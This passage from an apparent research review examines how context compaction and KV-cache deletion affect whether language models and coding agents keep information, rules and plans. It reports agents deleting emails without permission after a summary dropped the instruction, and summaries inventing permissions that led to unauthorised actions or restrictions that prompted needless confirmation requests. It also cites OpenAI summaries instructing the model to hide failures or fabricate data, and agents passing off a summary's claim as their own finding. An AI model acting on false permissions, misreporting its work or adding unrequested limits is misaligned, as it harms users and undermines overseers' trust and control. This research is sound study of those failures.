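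His argument rules out a choice that differs between runs with the same text, but not one that all such runs share, like the word in the letter-counting program. A model may favour a certain number before anyone asks, and researchers could look for that preference in its hidden state. The spread of answers in his experiment makes a firm shared choice unlikely, but only for the models and prompt he used.

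The same caution applies to a model's stated reasons. The models explained whichever option the software had picked, much as people did in the choice-blindness experiments. If a user asks an agent why it edited a file, the answer is new text written after the edit. A reason that appears in the transcript before the edit is better evidence because it could have influenced the edit, though the model may have relied on something else.

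Asking beforehand has its own problem for both programmers and agents, because the answer becomes a note that can influence what they do next. With an agent, however, a researcher can copy the session, ask one copy what it will do next, and let the others continue without the question. The question can't influence those other copies, so if they usually do what the first copy predicted, the prediction was a good guide to the agent's next step.

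## Reading the same notes without the work that produced them

A model with its complete transcript can recompute its hidden results and continue after a pause. But long reasoning takes up memory, so some software deletes parts of it and keeps only a summary. The model writes that summary while it still has access to the full reasoning, so the keys and values stored for the summary's tokens depend on the reasoning as well as on the summary's own words. After the deletion, the software can keep those keys and values or compute new ones from the summary alone. In *MEMENTO*, a Microsoft Research study, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this choice makes a difference.

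### Training a model to work from its own summaries

MEMENTO is named after a film about a man who can't form new memories and relies on notes. A MEMENTO model reasons in blocks. After each block, it writes a short summary, and the software removes the block from the KV cache. The model then continues from the question and its summaries so far.

One problem asks for all arithmetic sequences of integers that start at 4 and contain both 24 and 34, and the sum of their tenth terms. In its first block, the model Qwen3-32B works out that the step between terms must divide both 20 and 30. Its summary keeps the general formula, the two conditions and the four possible steps, 1, 2, 5 and 10. That is enough to finish the problem, since the tenth terms are 13, 22, 49 and 94, which add up to 178.

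Kontonis and colleagues built their training data from 228,000 existing pieces of model reasoning. A language model rated each gap between sentences as a place to stop, an algorithm chose where to cut the reasoning into blocks, and a language model summarized each block. Another model call graded each summary on whether it could entirely replace its block, and weak summaries went back for revision. At the first attempt 28% passed, and after revision 92% did. Blocks average about 1,150 tokens and summaries 194.

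The models first learned the format with all the text visible. They then trained with each finished block hidden from everything after its summary. The summary could still attend to the block, so its keys and values were always computed with access to the full reasoning.

Working this way reduced accuracy somewhat. Qwen3-32B solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 75.2% for the original model. Accuracy fell further for the smaller Qwen3-8B, but reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then raised it to 64.9%, about level with the 64.7% of a version trained on the same reasoning without summaries.

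### One summary, two sets of hidden results

Kontonis and colleagues ran their main comparison on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, using Qwen3-8B before reinforcement learning. In the normal condition, the model writes a summary while it can see the block. The software then deletes the block but keeps the summary's keys and values.

In the restart condition, the model writes the summary the same way, with the block still in context. The software then discards the whole cache and runs the model over the question and the summaries, without any of the blocks. This gives the summary tokens new keys and values, which the model uses to start its next block. An agent that continues from a text summary after compaction is in much the same position.

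The model solved 66.1% of the problems in the normal condition, averaged over 64 attempts at each, and 50.8% with restarts, averaged over 8 attempts. The difference of 15.3 percentage points has a standard error of at most about 3.4 points from sampling the answers, so it is too large to be explained by chance in the sampling. However, the result comes from one model and one competition.

Kontonis and colleagues describe the summary text as identical in both conditions, which is true at each restart but not over a whole run. After the first restart, the model reasons from different hidden results, so it may write a different second block and summary. The drop therefore combines the direct effect of several restarts with the effect of any worse reasoning and summaries that followed.

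The result is consistent with the claim that a complete transcript determines a model's state, because the retained keys and values depend on text that the software has since deleted. Someone who had saved the deleted blocks could run the same model over everything again, hide each block at the same point, and get the same keys and values. The summaries alone aren't enough, because many different blocks could have led to the same summary, and each would have left different keys and values.

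The retained results also clearly illustrate the state behind a decision. Someone who read only the summaries would see no difference between the two conditions at the moment of a restart. If the developer had saved the blocks, she could read those too, but she still couldn't tell which parts the model was using.

The restarted model is in a similar position to the people who sorted items from their own week-old rules.

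### A passcode in a deleted block

Kontonis and colleagues tested what the retained results contain by inserting a random five-digit passcode into the second block of real reasoning about AIME 2025 problems. The summaries didn't mention the passcode. The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to guess the digits from the keys and values of one summary at a time. Random guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

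The probe got 65% of the digits right from the second block's summary in Qwen3-8B and 71% in Qwen3-32B. It still got 27% and 23% right from the third summary, which the models computed after the passcode was gone, so some of the signal had passed from one summary to the next. As expected, it did no better than chance from the first summary, which came before the passcode.

These traces are faint. If the probe's errors on different digits are independent, it gets the whole passcode right about 12% of the time at 65% accuracy per digit, and about once in 700 attempts at 27%. In both models, the later layers held more of the signal than the early ones.

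Kontonis and colleagues repeated the test on a tiny four-layer network trained on made-up sequences of digits and running sums. There the probe got 26% of the digits right one block later and about 13% seven blocks later. During training, the network's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, but the amount of information that leaked past the deletions barely changed. They conclude that the leak comes from the architecture and that models don't have to learn it.

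However, the passcode was unrelated to the mathematics. The probes show that information about a deleted block survives, but not that this information is what helped the model solve problems. A model might also need training to use information that leaks on its own.

### How much fits in a token

A rough calculation shows how much room hidden results have compared with words. Qwen3-8B chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 150,000. One such choice carries at most

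log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2 bits

where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For each token, the KV cache stores a key and a value in each of 36 layers. Each key or value consists of 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers of 16 bits. A single value vector thus has room for 16,384 bits, about 950 times as much as the token. The total for one token is

36 × 2 × 1,024 × 16 = 1,179,648 bits

or about 69,000 times as much. The text of an average deleted block comes to at most 1,150 × 17.2 = 19,780 bits, so the cache for a single token has room for the whole block about sixty times over.

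But the passcode amounts to only 16.6 bits, less than one token can carry, and the probe couldn't reliably recover even that from an entire summary. The 1.18 million bits measure storage space. The model computes the stored numbers from text, so most possible combinations never occur. Many small differences between the numbers also have no effect on the next token, and the model can use only patterns that its later layers can read.

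Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, measured this last limit. They let a model read that register S is online and then that register M mirrors S. They deleted the first statement, kept the cached results for the second, and asked about M. Qwen3-8B's answer followed the deleted value in all 99 items where that value affected the answer at all. In a repeat with 256 pairs of items, the deleted value affected the answer in about half.

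When the deleted value had only two possibilities, the model recovered it 93% of the time in a multiple-choice format. With four, it did no better than chance, and it never recovered a three-digit number exactly in 192 attempts. A probe could detect from the same cached results whether the number was above 500 at least 93% of the time, but the models couldn't use that information. When Cai and Cai asked them the same thing, they answered correctly only 42% to 59% of the time.

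In *KV-PRM*, Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove, under simplifying assumptions, that cached results hold more information per position than text, by a factor that grows with the size of the hidden vectors. They then trained two graders to judge a model's reasoning, one from its cache and the other from the text. The cache grader did as well as the text grader, and often better, with a small fraction of the computation. The text grader had the full text, so the cache's greater density doesn't mean that it contained anything extra here.

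### Traces of deleted text in other models

Other studies from 2026 have found such traces in models without MEMENTO's training. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, told models to cancel an order only if its status was "pending". After a model had read the order, Li changed the status to "shipped" but replaced only the cached results for the status itself. This had almost no effect on the decision in three model families and a small effect in a fourth. When the models recomputed everything after the status, they refused to cancel, as the rule required.

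The models had apparently drawn the conclusion while reading and stored it at later tokens, often punctuation marks and line breaks. In one test, Li copied in the cached results for the opposite conclusion, and the models followed those instead of the status in the text. But when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning before deciding, it consulted the status again, and replacing the status alone was enough to correct its decision.

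If an agent has read a malicious instruction in a file, removing the instruction's own entries from the cache may therefore not remove its influence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, point out that exact removal requires recomputing everything after the deleted passage, and train a method that approximates it with less computation.

How far the traces reach depends on the model. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) had five models read a secret code followed by filler text, while the software kept only the latest 512 tokens in the cache. They then asked the models to pick the code from four options. When the models recomputed the cache from the text of those 512 tokens alone, which no longer included the code, they did about as well as guessing.

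With the original cached results, accuracy just after the code's own entries became unavailable ranged from 32% for the smallest model to 100% for Meta's Muse Glimmer. In a variant with a longer introduction to the code, Glimmer still got 96% right eight tokens later, while two small Qwen models had fallen to near chance. Glimmer and Mistral 7B, the other model that kept the information well, both have layers designed to see only a limited stretch of recent text. DeLise and Cromelin suggest that training with such layers may teach a model to pass information forward, although the models also differ in size and in other ways.

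Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, measured the effect of rebuilding the later results. One of their 600 cases says that Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, created the character Abe Sapien. A later update names Andrew Stanton of Pixar as the creator. They hid the original statement that linked the character to Mignola, and so to Dark Horse Comics, but left the company's name in the text. They then asked who had employed the creator according to the earlier records.

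With the old cached results for the remaining text, three models gave the right historical answer in 74% to 82% of cases. When Zhou and colleagues had the models rebuild those results without the hidden statement, accuracy fell by 20 to 41 percentage points. Deleting text also shifts the position of what follows, so they tested whether that shift could explain the loss. Moving the old results to new positions without rebuilding them changed accuracy by about one point at most.

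Rebuilding did help on questions about the current creator. It raised accuracy from 86% to 94% in one Qwen model and from 84% to 96% in another, presumably because traces of the old fact had been interfering.

Zhou and colleagues removed a statement that the historical question depended on, so nobody could have answered it reliably from the remaining text. A MEMENTO summary, by contrast, is supposed to contain everything the next block needs. In real conversations, where people often repeat important facts, Cai and Cai found that retained results gave no detectable gain in accuracy over reading the same passages afresh.

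### Models trained to restart from text

Some of MEMENTO's 15-point drop in accuracy may have another cause. In the second stage of training, the model always continued from summaries whose keys and values it had computed with the block in view, so that stage hadn't prepared it for the restarts.

In *InftyThink*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained models for a situation much like the restart condition. The model reasons for a limited stretch, writes a summary, and starts again with only the question and that summary. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 44.0% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 32.9% for the same model trained to reason without breaks. Part of the improvement probably comes from being able to reason for longer in total, but restarting from text doesn't have to lower accuracy.

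Yan and colleagues also tested restarts on a small model that hadn't been trained to use them. On difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 34.7% with unbroken reasoning to 26.8% when it restarted from its own summaries. A version trained to restart scored 35.5%. They attribute the loss mainly to the untrained model's unfamiliarity with restarting. On AIME 2024, however, the untrained model did slightly better with restarts, so unfamiliarity doesn't hurt on every task.

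Reinforcement learning can improve the summaries, because a model that leaves out something it needs is less likely to reach the right answer and earn the reward. *InftyThink+* (2026) adds it to Yan and colleagues' method. *Accordion-Thinking* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train models that keep all their earlier summaries but none of the detailed reasoning, as in MEMENTO. After being shown examples of good summaries, these models still did worse with summaries alone than with the full text, but the gap closed during reinforcement learning.

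*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) uses no separate summaries. Its model reasons in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the software clears the cache, and the model rereads the question and roughly the last 4,000 tokens of its reasoning. A small model trained this way could reason for up to 24,000 tokens in total, and it matched or beat one trained to keep all 24,000 in view. Existing reasoning models recovered most of their usual performance under the same scheme without training. However, 4,000 tokens of recent reasoning is far more than a 194-token summary.

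A restart can also succeed when the text leaves out something the model had worked out, because the model can sometimes work it out again. *AbridgeKV* (2026) reports that when software removes a result that a model needs from the cache, the model tends to recompute it, which makes its output longer. Kontonis and colleagues limited each attempt to about 32,000 tokens, so on hard problems the restarted model might have reached that limit while repeating earlier work.

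Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain everything, since the models that Zhou and colleagues tested had no special training with retained results and still lost accuracy when they rebuilt those results. But the methods that train models to restart show that text can carry much of what a mathematical problem requires. The 15 points therefore measure how much one model, trained with retained results, came to depend on them, not how much information words can't carry.

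A more direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same blocks and summaries, one with retained results and one with restarts, and then test each copy under both conditions. If the copy trained with restarts did as well with restarts as the other did with retained results, most of the drop would come from training. If it did worse, the summaries would be leaving out something useful that the hidden results had preserved.

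## How well agents finish tasks from summaries

MEMENTO's summaries only had to help a model finish a mathematics problem. An agent may have read dozens of files, changed some of them, dropped several ideas and been told to leave certain things alone. After a compaction, it has only the summary and the files. The continuation test checks whether it can still finish the task.

### What happens in a compaction

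*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how popular coding agents compact their transcripts in much the same way. When a transcript in OpenAI's Codex passes a limit somewhat below the size of the context window, the software sends the whole transcript to the model with a fixed request for a summary, which then replaces the transcript. Google's Gemini CLI does this at an adjustable percentage of the window. Anthropic's Claude Code first tries measures that take less computation, such as shortening large tool outputs, and the open-source agent OpenCode can also delete the results of old commands.

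The summary request used with OpenCode in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists six things to include: what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next, important technical decisions and the reasons for them, and any user requests, constraints or preferences that should persist.

Agents differ in what they keep besides the summary. In *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026), the agent keeps the original task instruction and its most recent steps word for word. In Salle and colleagues' setup, the agent keeps only the developer's standing instructions, so it loses any part of the user's request that the summary doesn't restate.

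Most agents store the full transcript on disk, but summarising it afresh for every query would be slow and expensive. In an example from Tirmazi and colleagues, reading an 800,000-token session with Claude Fable 5 costs $8, and writing a 100,000-token summary costs another $5 and takes about 26 minutes. Agents therefore keep the summary and build the next one on it. Anything left out of the first summary will be missing from later ones too, unless the agent comes across it again. Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

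The model also writes the summary before anyone knows what the agent will need later. Even when the model knows what will be needed, prose can be a poor way to store many unrelated facts. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether an item was among them. After compaction, the answers were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for checking membership in a set, made far fewer errors in the same amount of space.

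### Two hundred interrupted tasks

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents can finish a task from a summary. It uses 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its earlier runs. The agent searched the web for the answer to an obscure question in 79 of them, fixed a problem in a real software project in 96, and worked with files and tools in a simulated workplace in 25.

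For each task, the experiment used one successful run, cut a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. A model summarised everything before the cut in about a tenth as many characters. The agent then continued the task from the original instruction, the summary and the files as they were at the cut. It could take only as many actions as the successful run took after the cut. If that run had 14 actions and the cut came after the third, the agent got 11.

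Chen and colleagues tested twelve models as summarisers and ran the agent three times from each summary. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, ranging from 46.0% with summaries by the worst model to 68.5% with summaries by the best, Claude Opus 5.

The summaries may not account for all of the shortfall from 100%. Chen and colleagues compare these results with the original runs, not with fresh continuations from the full history under the same action limit. Even an agent with the full history might have needed a few more actions than the single run that set its limit. This matters more for coding, where successful continuations typically used 86% of the allowed actions, than for search, where they typically used 55%.

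The effect of a later cut depended on the kind of task. Chen and colleagues also ran the agent with no history or summary to see how much it could do from the task instruction and the files alone. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent finished. For runs with a summary, this is the average over the twelve summarisers.

| What the agent had | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
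| Search: question only | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Search: question and summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Coding: instruction and original files | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Coding: instruction and files as at the cut | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Coding: instruction, files as at the cut, and summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |

The web keeps no record of an agent's search, so whatever the agent has learned about the possible answers is only in its transcript. A later cut removes more of that information and leaves fewer actions to find it again. Success rates fell between the first cut and the last both with and without a summary, but the summary added 26 or 27 percentage points at every cut, so summaries didn't become less useful later on.

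In coding tasks, more of the progress is saved in the files. The agent had edited at least one file by the quarter mark in 30% of the tasks, by the halfway mark in 71% and by the three-quarter mark in 88%. It finished 86.9% of the tasks in which it had already made an edit, compared with 53.0% of the others. Whether it had also run tests made almost no difference. By the last cut, many tasks were nearly done, and 41% of the successful continuations needed at most two more actions.

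An agent can read its own edits, much as a returning programmer can recover partial results from her code. At the last cut, the edited files alone raised success from 15.6% to 71.9%, and the summary added 14 points more. At the first cut, the summary didn't help. The agent had usually changed nothing by then, and the summary, at a tenth of a short history, was only about 230 tokens long.

### Repeated work and lost question marks

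More than 90% of the failed continuations ran out of actions. The rest stopped early, for instance with a wrong answer.

To find out what had gone wrong, Chen and colleagues had a language model list everything in each history that the agent would need to continue, about 28 items per task. The summaries preserved 69% of these items, omitted 25% and distorted 6%. When a summary left out an important fact, agents that failed were 18 percentage points more likely to have repeated work they had already finished. Nearly all the failed agents tried to recover lost information, and many apparently used up their actions doing so.

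Other summaries turned a guess into a conclusion, as if the programmer's "Discount applied twice?" had lost its question mark. She might then rewrite the discount code without checking whether it was at fault. Chen and colleagues found this error in 57% of the continuations that stopped early and 46% of those that ran out of actions. When it occurred, agents did fewer redundant searches and were slightly more likely to act on something unverified. They were also more likely to act on unverified guesses when the summary got facts wrong or changed the task's goals.

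Chen and colleagues compared failed continuations only with one another. They don't report how often successful continuations started from summaries with the same errors, so these figures are a clue to how agents fail but can't be used to measure how much each error contributes.

A summary can also help an agent that is stuck. In one search task, the agent had to name the publisher of an article about a critic whom someone had called "a gift to the world". It worked through about fifty critics in 145 rounds without settling on one. The right article, on the novelist Chinua Achebe, had appeared in its search results in round 22, but the agent hadn't opened the link. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary of the run listed the article as a likely answer that still needed checking. With that summary, the agent finished in three actions, compared with another 49 in the original run.

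### Why another study found little loss

Salle and colleagues studied much longer sessions, in which agents reproduced AI research papers, rebuilt command-line programs they could run but not read, or gave small language models further training. They triggered compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest.

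Its scores hardly changed, and neither did those of Claude Opus 4.6. Both models have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a window of 400,000, scored 0.38 out of 1 on the research papers when it compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it compacted at 260,000 or later. No other method of compaction beat ordinary summaries. Even saving the full history in a file the agent could consult did not improve scores, so missing details probably did not limit the agents' performance.

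One reason for the contrast with *CompAct-Bench* is that all three kinds of task produce files. These tasks are like the coding tasks that Chen and colleagues cut late, where agents did well, and unlike searching the web for one obscure fact.

The limits on the agents probably matter as much. Salle and colleagues gave them six or ten hours, so an agent that reread its files or repeated an experiment lost some time but carried on. In Chen and colleagues' test, the same extra steps could use up an agent's last action and make it fail a task it would otherwise have finished. Most of the failures in that test happened this way.

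The two studies also scored tasks differently. Chen and colleagues counted a task as either finished or not, while Salle and colleagues gave partial credit and left out runs that produced no valid result. A small setback would therefore lower Salle and colleagues' scores only slightly.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Chen and colleagues started with tasks the agent had always solved, so its success rate could only fall. Salle and colleagues compared frequent compaction with less frequent compaction. GPT-5.4 still compacted about twice per run at the highest setting, so any harm from the first compaction would have been present at every setting. Salle and colleagues ran only eleven tasks, twice each per setting, which is too few to rule out a modest loss.

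Repeating Chen and colleagues' search tasks with twice as many actions would test how much the budget matters. If most of the failures disappeared, it would mean that agents working from summaries could finish but needed more time. For now, the evidence suggests that an agent can usually finish from a summary when its progress is saved in files and it has time to redo what is missing.

### Instructions that disappear

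Summaries can lose important information even when scores stay steady. Agents that rebuilt programs had to follow three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. Although the request for the summary explicitly mentioned constraints, the first summary of a run left out nearly one of the three rules on average, the tenth nearly two, and the thirtieth 2.65.

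Part of that rise probably comes from differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the GPT models wrote most of the later summaries because they compacted more often. But a rule missing from one summary is unlikely to return in the next, because nothing else in the agent's surroundings contains it. An agent can tell from a half-built program what it is building, but not that it must stay off the internet.

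Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 sessions between real users and a coding agent. The summaries preserved 81% of the users' 269 constraints. They lost only 6% of the constraints about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without knowing what the user prohibited.

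Agents didn't clearly break more rules when summaries dropped them. In the runs without an earlier violation, agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the summaries that had dropped it and 0.3% of those that had kept it, a difference that could easily be chance. With the real users, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again, compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones, which is also inconclusive. When Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules, it usually did so before its first compaction.

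An experiment with an email inbox gives stronger evidence. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them when it received a message such as "continue".

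The summary lost the instruction in 75 of the sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). When the summary kept the instruction, the agent deleted emails in only 2 of 25 sessions (8%). The sessions came from 20 random starting points with five different messages each, so they weren't fully independent, but the difference is large. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The summary may sometimes have changed the task as well. In one session, it turned a request for suggestions into the job of deleting promotional emails and spam.

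Wang and colleagues then inserted instructions of this kind into long conversations. Summaries and other methods of shortening the conversations kept 17% of the instructions on average. The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

These losses are much heavier than those in Salle and colleagues' user sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models, and they built many of their conversations by joining separate ones on similar topics, so a summariser may have treated an early instruction as part of a finished task. Losses also varied widely between models. In the program-building tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 lost about a sixth of the rules and GPT-5.3-Codex lost nine tenths.

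Summaries kept instructions more often when the conversation was shorter, when the user had marked the instruction as important, and usually when it came near the end. Repeating an instruction also helped, up to a point. A separate list of instructions worked far better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy out any lasting instructions and attach them to the summary. The list kept more than 90% of these instructions. On questions with one compliant and one non-compliant answer, models chose the compliant one at least 93% of the time with the list and about 54% without it.

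### Rules and approvals that nobody gave

Summaries can also contain rules and permissions with no basis in the transcript. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave small open models office and coding tasks with a hidden record of which actions they could take and which needed approval. After a compaction, the agent's only information about the task was its own summary.

Two AI readers checked the summaries that a simple program had flagged. They found an unsupported restriction in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of another's, and an unsupported permission in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers saw only flagged summaries, and two people who checked a sample found more cases than the AI readers had.

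Larger models have this problem too. Chu cites OpenAI's reports on summaries that its models wrote during training. Some contained instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. In another case, the model invented restrictions on its task and followed them after the compaction. OpenAI reports that better grading during training made the problem rarer in later runs.

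False permissions were rare but could do harm. In one task, a manager approved the renaming of a folder and later withdrew the approval, but the agent's summary still listed it as valid. To measure the effect of these false permissions, Chu restored each session to the moment of compaction and ran it again with the false sentences replaced by harmless filler. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. With the full history instead of a summary, there were none. Chu decided to pool these runs only after seeing the results, and the reduction was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

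Removing false restrictions had less effect. In the main planned test, agents asked for unnecessary or misdirected confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the filler, which is not a reliable difference. A second test found a somewhat larger drop, but a third didn't confirm it.

Many of these restrictions began with a mistake about the target. In one case, an agent asked to publish to "release notes for version 4.2", and the system refused because the permitted target was "release-notes". The summary then listed approval as a requirement for publishing the notes, apparently in place of the correct target. Removing that sentence still left the agent without the correct target. When Chu replaced the false restrictions with the true permissions, including the correct target, the number of runs in which agents asked for confirmation fell from 126 to 43.

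Other restrictions started as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases from the tasks Chu used to develop the study, the agent had already wondered in its reasoning whether the action needed approval, and the doubt became a requirement in the summary. The system prompt had encouraged such doubts with the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one that required approval only for actions named in the rules or the user's request. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. The new sentence was true in all of Chu's tasks, but it could lead an agent to skip an approval it needs where some requirements are unwritten.

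## Whether a decision survives being summarised

An agent that can finish its task from a summary may still do it differently than it would have with its full history. Woolford and Suzuki applied the same-decision test to a coding session in which the agent changed course right after a compaction.

### A plan that became impossible

The session came from a program that produces software projects in bulk. The model Qwen3.8-27B does the programming, while Claude Sonnet, also a model, plays a user who gives directions but doesn't check the code closely. Qwen runs in Pi, an open-source program for coding agents.

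In this session, the user complained that text copied from Pi's screen with the mouse came out with extra line breaks, spaces and indentation. The user asked the agent to find the cause, fix one case with an ordinary Pi extension (an add-on), and report what an extension couldn't do.

The agent investigated for 333 log entries. In its reasoning, it worked out that Pi gives extensions access to the object that runs Pi's whole text interface (TUI). An extension could put an invisible item on the screen, use it to get that object, and change the object's copying function so that it cleans up the text. Programmers call this *hooking* the function. The agent wrote "decision: capture the TUI via an invisible widget and wrap the instance method".

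Then, before the agent had written any of the extension, its context window filled up and the software compacted the history. Afterwards the agent wrote that there were "no hooks for clipboard/selection", built a workaround and told the user that the copying couldn't be hooked. When the user objected, it found the hook again. The code it needed had been on disk the whole time, so the original plan was still possible after the compaction.

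### Restarting from one frozen moment

The copy that Woolford and Suzuki froze just before that compaction included the project files and the terminal log. Every run in their main experiment started from this copy and continued until the agent handed control back to the user or 90 minutes had passed. They varied only the method of compaction.

By default, Pi has the model write a summary under headings such as "Key Decisions" and "Next Steps". A popular add-on, pi-vcc, instead uses fixed rules to produce a digest containing the start of the user's request, lists of files and the most recent work.

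The third method, TC, is Woolford's own. It also follows fixed rules, but it keeps all the user's messages and everything the agent wrote outside its reasoning, word for word and in order, with a short record of each command. TC removes the reasoning and the command output, tells the agent they are gone, and gives it a tool for searching the full log. Unlike pi-vcc's search tool, this one can return old reasoning.

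A run counted as keeping the plan if the agent's saved code hooked Pi's own mouse copying. Any other solution counted as a change, even a good one. Three instances of Claude Opus scored the code without knowing which method had produced it, and they agreed on every run. Woolford and Suzuki had registered in advance their hypotheses and definition of keeping the plan.

For comparison, they also ran the session 15 times with compaction switched off.

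| What the agent continued from | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| Full history | 15 of 15 |
| TC's ordered record | 24 of 35 |
| TC's record, without guidance | 20 of 35 |
| TC's record, without access to earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| Pi's standard summary | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc's digest | 12 of 35 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra: TC's record, without access to earlier reasoning | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra: Pi's standard summary | 0 of 20 |

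With the full history, the agent kept its plan in all fifteen runs, so chance can explain few of the changes in the other runs, although this result is still compatible with a true rate of about 80%. The full-history runs needed a larger context window and therefore a more heavily compressed copy of the model. When Woolford and Suzuki ran TC ten times on that copy, the agent kept the plan in seven, about as often as before, so the copy doesn't seem to favour keeping it.

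TC did reliably better than the standard summary (p = 0.005) and the digest (p = 0.003). It closed about half the gap between them and the full history, but the agent still changed its plan in nearly a third of the TC runs.

### Two carriers of a decision

TC differs from the other methods in several ways, so Woolford and Suzuki removed two of its features in turn. They first removed the guidance, which is text for the agent on what TC has cut, how far to trust what remains and how to recover the rest. The agent kept its plan in 20 of 35 runs instead of 24, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). With so few runs, only a large effect would have shown up.

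In the other variant, the look-up tool could no longer return reasoning, so the agent could not reread its decision, which it had stated only there. The agent still kept the plan in 40 of 70 runs, compared with 25 of 70 for the summary and the digest together (p = 0.006).

Woolford and Suzuki explain this by distinguishing two *carriers* of a decision. One is its explicit statement, here the line in the reasoning. The other is its implicit consequences, which are what the agent then wrote and did because of it. When the agent first formed the plan in its reasoning, it also wrote in its visible text that it would "check how the extension UI context is wired to the TUI instance". It then searched the code for that connection. TC keeps the sentence and a record of the searches, and a reader could guess from them that the agent expected to reach the interface object.

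In the variant without access to reasoning, 21 of the 28 runs that quoted or paraphrased that sentence kept the plan (75%), compared with 19 of the other 42 (45%). The programmer's surroundings might help her in the same way. If she had opened the cache code and left a marker in it, she might guess on her return that she had suspected the cache, although her note didn't mention it.

The explicit statement seems to work well when an agent gets it back in time. With the full version of TC, agents used the look-up tool 37 times, mostly to recover the exact output of a command. Eight queries were about the design or earlier decisions, and six of those returned the plan. Five of the six agents adopted it at once and kept it. The sixth looked it up only after rereading the code without the plan in mind, and still told the user that the built-in copying couldn't be replaced.

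Without the guidance, no agent asked about the design, even though the tool could still have returned the plan. So the guidance seems to have changed what agents looked for, whether or not it changed how often they kept the plan.

### Doubts the agent had already settled

After scoring the runs, Woolford and Suzuki used AI tools to help examine the agents' reasoning and see how the plan got lost. In the main comparison of the three methods, agents changed plans in 56 of 105 runs. In 35 of those, the agent had concluded that an extension couldn't hook Pi's copying. It had considered and resolved this doubt before the compaction, but none of the shortened histories included the resolution.

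Agents with the full history raised similar doubts. In six of the 15 uncompacted runs, the agent questioned whether the copying was hard to hook, whether a hook would be fragile, or whether a hook would count as an ordinary extension. Each time it chose the hook, usually within an entry or two. After a compaction, an agent could easily reach the same doubt by reading the code, but it also had to work out the answer again.

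In some runs the agent's interpretation of the task changed instead. One agent found the hook again but rejected it as "not a 'normal pi extension'", although it had already settled that question before the compaction. Another called the hook "the real fix" but built a separate command and left the hook for later.

Nearly every agent that kept the plan after a compaction had reread the file that sets up the copying. But agents interpreted the same lines in opposite ways. One concluded that the function was "fixed at construction", so an extension couldn't change it. Another saw a property that an extension could overwrite, and planned to do so.

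Across all the compacted Qwen runs, agents that described the hook as workable before rereading the file kept the plan in 65 of 76 cases (86%). Agents that reread the file without having mentioned the hook kept the plan in 38 of 86 cases (44%).

The 86% and 44% don't show that having the plan in mind caused the difference. An agent that calls a hook workable has already taken the main step towards building one. It may also have reasoned more carefully throughout the run or had a better record to work from. To test the effect directly, one could add a sentence about the hook to some copies of the same shortened history and compare the results.

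### Taking a summary's verdict for one's own

In 26 of its 35 standard summaries, Qwen stated flatly that an extension could not hook or reach Pi's copying. Agents sometimes treated this claim as their own finding. One wrote "I confirmed earlier there's no public API to intercept copySelection", although it had got this from the summary. Another said it recalled the claim from the summary, then relied on it without checking.

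Most agents knew they were working from a second-hand account. Twelve of the 35 doubted a claim in the summary and checked it. The claim was almost always about trailing spaces, which a quick test could settle. Woolford and Suzuki compare the agents that defended the verdict to people in choice-blindness experiments who justify a choice they never made.

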